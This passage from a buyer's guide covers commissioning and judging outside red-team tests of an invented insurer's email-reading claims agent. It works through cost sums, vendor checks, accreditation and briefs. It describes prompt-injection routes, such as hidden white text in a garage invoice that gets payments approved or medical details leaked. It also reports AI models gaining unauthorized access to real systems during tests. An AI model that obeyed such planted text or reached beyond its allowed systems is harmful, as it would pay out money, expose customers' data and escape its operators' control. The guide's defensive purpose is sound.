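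### When outside help is wasted

Organizations most often waste money on specialists by paying them to find flaws that are already known. The insurer's security team has known for months that its live chatbot can look up any customer. A tester would find this flaw on the first morning, report it as the most serious finding and charge the insurer for the day. The insurer should fix it before the test, so that the tester spends the time looking for flaws the team doesn't know about.

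The same applies if nobody will act on the report. Cobalt's customers, for example, had fixed only 38% of their high-risk AI and LLM flaws. Before signing a contract, the insurer should set aside an engineer's time for fixes and decide who can switch off a feature that nobody can fix.

A test of System A would also be poor value because little can go wrong there. Testing a system a month before its replacement is of little use unless the new one will have the same tools and permissions.

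### Whether a €40,000 test pays for itself

A specialist offers to test System C for €40,000. The insurer estimates that an attacker could get 400 payments of €1,000 approved before the finance department's daily check, for a loss of €400,000. If *L* is the loss and *C* the cost of the test, the test pays for itself within a year when it reduces the yearly chance of that loss by more than *C*/*L*:

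€40,000 / €400,000 = 0.10, or 10 percentage points

The insurer can use this calculation without knowing the exact chance of an attack. It only has to decide whether a reduction of 10 percentage points is plausible. If it thinks the chance is 6% to begin with, no test can reduce it by that much.

Suppose the insurer puts the chance at 20%. A test reduces that chance only if the tester finds the route an attacker would have used and the insurer then closes it. With a 70% chance of finding the route and an 80% chance of closing it, the reduction is 0.20 × 0.70 × 0.80, or 11.2 percentage points. The test then prevents an average of €44,800 in losses, slightly more than it costs. If the insurer closed only 38% of what the tester found, the average would fall to €21,280, and the insurer would lose almost half of what it paid for the test.

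If the insurer lowers the payment limit to €100, the same 400 payments would cost it €40,000. The test would then pay for itself on that loss alone only if it prevented an attack that was otherwise certain. The lower limit also adds staff costs, because clerks must handle the larger claims. If there are 6,000 of these a year and each takes ten minutes at €40 an hour, the work costs €40,000 a year.

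A daily limit on System C's total payouts would be cheaper. A €20,000 limit would exceed the agent's total on a busy day when all payouts are legitimate, so clerks would seldom have to step in.

| Choice | Largest loss before the daily check | Average yearly loss | Cost in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | €400,000 | €80,000 | None |
| Test and repair | €400,000 | €35,200 | €40,000 |
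| Lower the limit to €100 per payment | €40,000 | €8,000 | €40,000 |
| Limit the daily total to €20,000 | €20,000 | €4,000 | Close to none |

*The invented insurer's options, with a 20% yearly chance of a successful attack unless a test reduces it. The cost of repairs is left out.*

On these figures, the daily total is clearly the best choice. An attacker could use up the day's allowance and make honest customers wait for their money, which the table leaves out, but that is a much smaller problem than losing €400,000.

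The sum also includes only stolen payments. System C reads claim files, some of which contain medical reports, and an injection might make it copy a customer's details into the reference line of a payment. Suppose such a leak would cost the insurer €360,000 in legal advice, notifications and lost customers. With the €100 limit in place, a successful attack that caused both harms would again cost €400,000, and the test would again pay for itself with a reduction of 10 points. This result depends on the estimate for the leak, which is much less certain than the one for the payments.

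Other factors left out of the estimate could raise or lower the value of the specialist's work. The insurer's staff could learn from watching the specialist, and the findings might apply to System B, but a change of model could make the results out of date within months. An average also doesn't show how bad the worst year would be. A company that could not survive a €400,000 loss has reason to pay more to avoid it than the average alone would justify.

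The insurer decides on the following plan:

| Gap | Action | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The live chatbot can look up any customer | Apply the restriction from the test copy | This week | Two days' work |
| System C has no limit on total payments | Limit the daily total to €20,000 | This week | One day's work |
| The logs do not connect payments to emails | Have the supplier add the connection | One month | €8,000 |
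| Two analysts lack practice in testing, interpreting results and detecting attacks | Train them, with automated tests on the copy | 15 weeks | €21,000 |
| Nobody can attack System C | Pay for one outside test after the repairs, with both analysts taking part | Two to three months | €40,000 |

*The invented insurer's plan.*

The organization does not hire a specialist because it would not have enough work for one full-time. It wants the outside test because the agent could leak medical reports, and would cancel the test if an engineer found a way to keep the agent from accessing them.

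### What has to stay in house

An organization can pay someone else to test its agent, but it must decide for itself which risks to accept. Under DORA, financial firms stay fully responsible for their legal obligations when they use an outside technology supplier, and the same principle makes sense for other organizations. A specialist can report that 3 emails in 200 get a payment approved. A named manager should then decide whether the insurer can accept that risk, based on their knowledge of its finances, its customers and what it would lose by switching the agent off.

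The insurer also has to keep knowledge of its own systems in-house. An outsider can map how claims data reaches System C, but an employee has to update the map after each change or it will be wrong. At least one employee should also understand attacks well enough to question the specialist's conclusions, though this person doesn't need to be as good an attacker. The analysts' training should be enough, particularly if they have seen the attacks succeed on their own copy.

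An organization can't wait for outside help in the first hours of an incident. At one fraudulent €1,000 payment every five minutes, the insurer would lose €48,000 in the four hours it took a specialist to arrive. The daily limit would cap that loss at €20,000, but the agent could still leak data. Somebody on duty must be able to switch off the payment tool, save the evidence and call the bank. The incident plan should list the specialist's telephone number after those three steps.

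## Choosing, briefing and checking an outside specialist

The insurer wants an outsider to attack a copy of System C because nobody on its own staff can do it well. For the same reason, its staff will struggle to tell a good specialist from a bad one, even after the work is finished. A security report with no serious findings could mean that the agent is safe or that the tester missed everything.

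Suppose the insurer thinks there is an 80% chance that System C has a serious flaw nobody has found. A skilled tester would miss such a flaw 20% of the time and an unskilled one 90% of the time, and neither reports flaws that don't exist. After a clean report from the skilled tester, the chance of a hidden flaw falls to 44%:

(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.44

After a clean report from the unskilled tester, it is still 78%. The insurer would have spent €40,000 and learned almost nothing, though the two reports might look the same.

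### Evidence that a non-specialist can check

A paid trial is the best way around this problem. The insurer still has the copy of System C from its own exercise, with planted flaws that no candidate has seen. It could pay two candidates €2,000 each to spend a day looking for the four flaws that depend on the model, and reject anyone who finds fewer than three. If a good tester has an 80% chance of finding each flaw, independently of the others, that tester passes 82% of the time. A poor tester with a 30% chance of finding each flaw passes 8% of the time. Four flaws are too few to rank two good candidates, but enough to screen out most poor ones. The person who planted the flaws can mark the results, and has to remove the flaws before the real test.

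Sample reports are cheaper to get, but practitioners in the 2026 interview study *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* said that companies often keep this work confidential, so a good firm may have no customer report it can share. It could instead write up an attack on a public practice system such as FinBot, which would show how it explains a finding.

The contract should name the people who will do the work and let the insurer approve any replacement, because a firm's reputation may rest on staff whom the customer never meets. *Organization Matters* interviewed 17 people, of whom more than half had under a year's experience of red teaming and none had more than about four years. It recruited them through social networks in China and included university researchers, so these figures don't describe the whole market, but they are a good reason to ask about the tester's own experience.

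A useful reference comes from a customer whose agent also reads strangers' messages and can act on them. It is better to ask what the customer changed because of the specialist's report, and whether any finding turned out to be wrong, than to ask whether the customer was satisfied. That customer may have been no better than the insurer at judging the work.

The insurer can also pay a second expert to spend half a day reading the winning proposal and listing what it leaves out. This expert should have no chance of getting the contract. Spotting a gap in a plan takes less time and skill than carrying out the plan, so an experienced tester at another insurer might review the proposal as a favour.

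### OWASP's criteria for suppliers

In February 2026, OWASP published *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0*, a buyer's guide to both testing firms and automated tools. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* describes the guide's lists of good and bad signs in a supplier. Good suppliers test the system with multi-turn conversations, produce findings specific to the customer, have a person verify the serious ones and explain how each could harm the business. Weak suppliers pass off a stock collection of jailbreaks (prompts that make a model break its safety rules) as their own work, or promise complete coverage. They may also examine only what the model writes and ignore the tools it operates, which for System C would mean ignoring the payments.

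The guide divides systems into simple ones, such as chatbots, and advanced ones, such as agents that call tools. The security firm usd, which sells this kind of testing, criticizes the division in its *OWASP “Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0”* (2026) because a supposedly simple chatbot may handle sensitive data or trigger actions. The insurer's System B supports this objection, since it would probably count as simple but could look up any customer's account. The firm also considers the guide too focused on automated tools. That criticism favours firms that sell human expertise, and usd describes automated attacks as groundwork, although they have become much better than that suggests.

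The insurer can turn the criteria into interview questions whose answers a non-specialist can judge:

| Question | Encouraging answer | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| How would you make System C pay a false claim? | A route from a particular email to a payment, with the step most likely to fail | "Our platform runs 10,000 jailbreaks" |
| When did an attack of yours last fail? | What the tester tried next, and when they gave up | No example |
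| How will you know that an attack worked? | The payment file contains a payment that should not be there | The tool gives it a high score |
| What will your test miss? | Specific routes, with reasons | "We cover everything" |
| Which AI services will see our material? | Named services, with the time each keeps the data | "Everything is secure" |

The question about failure is the hardest to answer from marketing material. Anyone who attacks agents for a living fails most of the time and should be able to describe those failures in detail.

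### What the certificates show

CREST, a nonprofit that accredits security firms, introduced two AI accreditations in the summer of 2026 that buyers can easily confuse. "AI-Enabled Penetration Testing" covers a firm's use of AI in its own testing, while "Security Testing of AI" covers its ability to test customers' AI systems. Simpson (2026), writing for CREST, explained the difference when applications for AI-Enabled Penetration Testing opened in July. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* names ten firms that have received that accreditation. Any of them could truthfully advertise a CREST accreditation for AI even if it had never attacked an agent, so buyers need to check the exact title on the certificate.

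CREST's "Security Testing of AI" is the relevant accreditation for System C. Tarre (2026), in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*, reports that CREST assesses a firm's technical expertise, the competence of its practitioners, its methods and quality controls, and the evidence behind its conclusions. The standard requires tests to cover the model as well as prompts, data sources, memory, tools and any other system that the AI's output affects. According to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*, non-members can apply too, but every applicant must hold CREST's ordinary penetration testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time.

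A firm with this accreditation has persuaded an independent body that it has a sound method and a background in ordinary security testing. This is useful to know because some attacks on agents require skill in both LLM and ordinary security testing. But CREST accredits the firm as a whole, so the tester it sends may still be inexperienced. The scheme has existed for only about three months, so nobody can yet know whether accredited firms find more flaws than others. A small firm with excellent testers may not have applied.

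Certificates for individuals are even less help at the moment, because ISC2's is not yet available and ISACA's is for security managers. A conventional penetration testing certificate shows that someone can attack networks and websites, which is part of the job. The insurer could use the CREST accreditation to draw up a shortlist, but should base its final choice on the trial.

### How much the instructions change the result

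A skilled tester can still produce a misleading result if the brief is poor. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words, and testers had anything from thirty minutes to two weeks.

The researchers then ran an experiment to see how much these differences matter. They took five real sets of instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, the UK's AI Security Institute and others, and had a model rewrite each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets. An attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each set and used them against five target models, making 22,500 attacks. Another model judged the 20,812 usable responses.

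| Instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| With worked examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm | 15.1% |
| Without a definition | 18.7% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |

*Results from Feffer and colleagues.*

These figures don't prove that adding examples to a brief would uncover more flaws. Whether the instructions included examples and definitions depended on which of five original texts the researchers had started from, and those texts also differed in other ways. The evidence on detail is stronger because the researchers varied it deliberately. Attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time when the instructions named only a broad kind of harm, 16.1% when they named a narrower one, and 17.3% when they named a specific example. The rise from 16.1% to 17.3% came entirely from psychological harm. For physical harm, the success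 rate against GLM-5.2 fell from 13.9% to 5.3% as the instructions became more specific, apparently because the model detected the dangerous request and refused.

After allowing for other factors, Feffer and colleagues estimated that a typical change in the kind of harm shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of 1.24, nearly as much as a typical change of target model (1.31). The main patterns also appeared when the attacker or the target was a frontier model.

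The study measured harmful text, so its findings don't cover how to word the insurer's brief about payments, but they do show that a success rate is hard to interpret without the instructions that produced it. The insurer should have the brief printed in the report, along with any instructions the tester gave to automated tools. If next year's tester works from a different brief, a lower success rate may not reflect better security.

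The choice of tools also limits what testers can find. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a bank that hires people to test its defences. Lockpicks are essential for testing the doors, but a tester who carries them while trying to talk their way past the staff may look suspicious. If the tools don't match the bank's priorities, the test can leave it with a false sense of security. Testers whose tool can only type into a chat window won't find out what System C does with an email attachment.

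The 2025 critique *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues more broadly that red teaming has concentrated on flaws in models and neglected the systems and people around them. For the insurer, these include the payment software and the finance department's daily check. *Organization Matters* adds that resistance and inertia within organizations can make red teaming less effective, and warns that it can become a formality. That study's participants dealt mainly with harmful content, but the warning applies equally to a test that a company buys to satisfy its board.

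### A weak brief and a good one

The insurer's €40,000 buys 20 days at €2,000 a day. The tester will spend three days studying the design, 11 attacking, two writing the report, two teaching the analysts and two retesting. Here is how a weak brief for System C compares with a good one:

| Line | Weak brief | Good brief |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | "Our claims AI" | A copy of System C with its inbox, attachments, model, payment tool and logs. The live system and all other companies' systems are out of bounds. |
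| Attackers | "Hackers" | A stranger who can only send email; a customer with a genuine claim; a garage that sends in repair invoices |
| Goals | "Check that it is secure" | Obtain a payment nobody is owed; get another customer's medical details into a payment's reference line; exceed the €20,000 daily limit. Two days are free for goals the tester chooses. |
| Access | "None, to keep it realistic" | The agent's instructions, the data-flow map, a list of the defences and the payment file |
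| Attempts | "As many as necessary" | At least 30 distinct methods, with time to adapt each to the defences, and 50 repeats of every attack that works |
| Data | "Covered by our confidentiality agreement" | Invented claims only; a list of the people and AI services that may see the material; deletion 30 days after the retest |
| Stop rules | None | Stop and telephone a named manager on reaching real data, the live system or another company's system |
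| Retest | "Available at extra cost" | Two days, within two months of the report, with reworded attacks |
| Transfer of skill | None | Both analysts join the tester for five of the attack days and keep the scripts |

A busy manager could easily send the weak brief. A tester could satisfy it by typing a few hundred stock jailbreaks into the agent and reporting that most of them failed.

**Attackers and goals.** Each attacker in the good brief starts from a different position. A stranger has to invent a claim, a customer already has one, and a garage can hide instructions in an invoice that the agent expects to receive. A test that included only the stranger might miss the easiest route. The goals are events the insurer can recognize without specialist knowledge, so it can check whether the tester achieved them. The brief includes two free days because a list written by people who lack the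 skill will leave something out.

**Access.** The insurer should share the system's design with the tester. Managers often want to withhold it because a real attacker would not have it, but a criminal can spend months learning what an employee could explain in an hour, and the insurer would be paying the tester €2,000 a day to guess. An attack that depends on inside knowledge may matter less, so the tester should record what an attacker would have needed to know for each successful attack.

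**Data.** The claims on the copy are invented, but the agent's instructions and the finished report are as sensitive as the team's threat model. The tester may pass this material to an AI service, since CREST's research found that 69% of penetration testing providers use AI. According to Help Net Security, OWASP recommends asking how long the supplier keeps the data, who can reach it, how the supplier isolates sensitive prompts, and whether another company's model receives any of it.

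A test can accidentally reach systems outside its intended setting. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that several Anthropic models, including Mythos 5, gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. Anthropic said a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Both parties presumably thought they knew how the environment was set up, so the insurer's brief should name the person who will check the isolation and say how. Before the first attack, an engineer could try to reach an outside website, the bank and the live claims database from inside the copy. All three attempts should fail. The copy still has to reach the model supplier, so the engineer should allow only that connection.

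**Retest and transfer of skill.** A retest that the insurer has to order separately may never happen, particularly if repairs run late. Paying for it in advance gives everyone a deadline. The analysts should run some of the attacks themselves, because they will have to repeat the tests when the supplier changes the model. If the tester refuses to hand over the scripts, the insurer will have to buy the same test again.

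Conventional security testing should be part of the same job or be done alongside it. OWASP's *AI security testing* treats it as one of three strategies for testing an AI system, along with attacks on the model and checks that the model still performs as intended. If two firms share the work, the brief has to specify which one tests the software between the model and the bank, or each may leave it to the other.

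### A dispute over permission and severity

In October 2026, Anthropic and the security startup Cathedral publicly disagreed about a completed test. Former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral only months earlier. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that AI agents had got in through third-party software. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) says Cathedral worked under an Anthropic programme that lets outside researchers test its systems and report what they find.

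Cathedral's account comes from a draft report that The Washington Post obtained. Cathedral's agents found a way in within 12 hours and reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages about advanced models. Cathedral concluded that ordinary weaknesses in business software could endanger even the most advanced organizations, and that American companies should treat this as a warning. It said it had accessed as little data as possible, in line with good research practice.

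Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but described it differently from Cathedral. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic cut off access the same day. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), Anthropic said the intrusion reached a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including some business contacts and basic account records, but not customers' conversations with the models, the code of the AI systems or the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic also accused Cathedral of overstating the danger to national security, not fully following the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done.

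The two companies agree on more than the headlines suggest, possibly including the 12 hours. Anthropic said that Cathedral had spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before it turned to the third-party tools. If Cathedral counted the 12 hours from that point, both accounts could be accurate. A good report would include the earlier failed attempts, because they show which defences worked.

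Each company also had an interest in its own version. Cathedral sells AI security tools and is seeking government contracts, so it benefits if the breach looks serious, while Anthropic benefits if it looks minor. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at The Washington Post's invitation. According to 凤凰网, he thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better, though such connections are difficult for everyone. His review supports Cathedral's account of the weakness but doesn't settle whether Cathedral kept to the rules.

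The insurer can negotiate specific terms with a named tester, whereas an open invitation to researchers has to use general rules. The brief can require a complete log of the tester's activity, which would settle most disputes about what happened. It can also define severity before anyone knows the results. For System C, the insurer might count a flaw as critical if it exposes any customer's medical details or lets an attacker take more than €20,000 in a day. The brief needs to address suppliers separately, because the insurer's permission to attack System C does not extend to the company that hosts its email.

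### How to read the report

The summary on the first page is usually the least informative part of a report. A board member should pick one serious finding and read it in full. Here is a poor one:

> System C is vulnerable to prompt injection. Severity: high. Recommendation: improve input filtering.

The insurer knew this before it hired anyone. A better report of the same flaw would read:

> An invoice from a garage contained white text stating that an assessor had approved the claim. The agent paid €1,000 in 19 of 50 attempts. The attacker needed only the public email address. The full email, the model version and the payment records are in the appendix. The payment software should look for the assessor's approval in the claims database, which incoming email cannot change.

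The insurer's analysts should also send the email to the copy 50 times themselves. They shouldn't expect exactly 19 payments, since the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 26% to 52%. But if they get none, either the supplier has changed the model or something in the report is wrong, and the tester should explain which. Help Net Security notes that OWASP treats reproducibility as essential and warns against severity scores that suppliers cannot explain. This check is much easier if the tester provides logs detailed enough to replay each step.

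The report should also make clear whether "19 of 50" means one email sent 50 times, as it does here, or 50 different emails.

The recommended fixes are good evidence of how well the tester understands the problem. If a report recommends only filters, the insurer has to predict how attackers will word their invoices, and an attacker can get past a filter by rewording one. The wording no longer matters if the payment software checks the database. The same approach works for the leak of medical details. The model currently writes the reference line of each payment. If the payment software filled it in with the claim number instead, the model couldn't put a diagnosis there.

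The section on limits deserves as much attention as the findings. It should list the routes the tester did not try, the attacks that failed and the version of the model tested. If nobody tested attachments in other languages, the insurer can restrict System C to attachments in the insurer's own language until somebody tests the others. Feffer and colleagues point out that an exercise cannot certify that harms it did not look for are absent, so the board should not accept "no critical findings" as a description of the agent's security.

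### Signs of a poor assessment

Some warning signs require no technical knowledge:

- The findings would fit any company's chatbot, and the word "payment" hardly appears.
- The tester typed every attack into a chat window, although System C takes its instructions from email.
- The report gives percentages without the number of attempts, or a risk score that nobody can recalculate.
- The main recommendation is to buy the tester's own product.
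- A tool produced the serious findings and no person confirmed them.
- The report lists no failed attacks and no untested routes.
- The people who did the work are not the ones named in the contract.

A single sign may have an innocent explanation. For example, a tester might recommend their own monitoring software because it is good, and the insurer can ask the second expert whether a cheaper product would do. When several signs appear together, the insurer should ask for the missing work before it pays in full. The contract could let the insurer withhold €8,000, a fifth of the fee, until the analysts have reproduced the serious findings and the tester has finished the retest.

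The insurer should not link the fee to the number of serious findings, because the tester would then have a reason to split one flaw into five or call a minor one critical. The manager responsible for System C also should not be able to approve the final payment alone, because the tester would know that this manager would prefer a short report.
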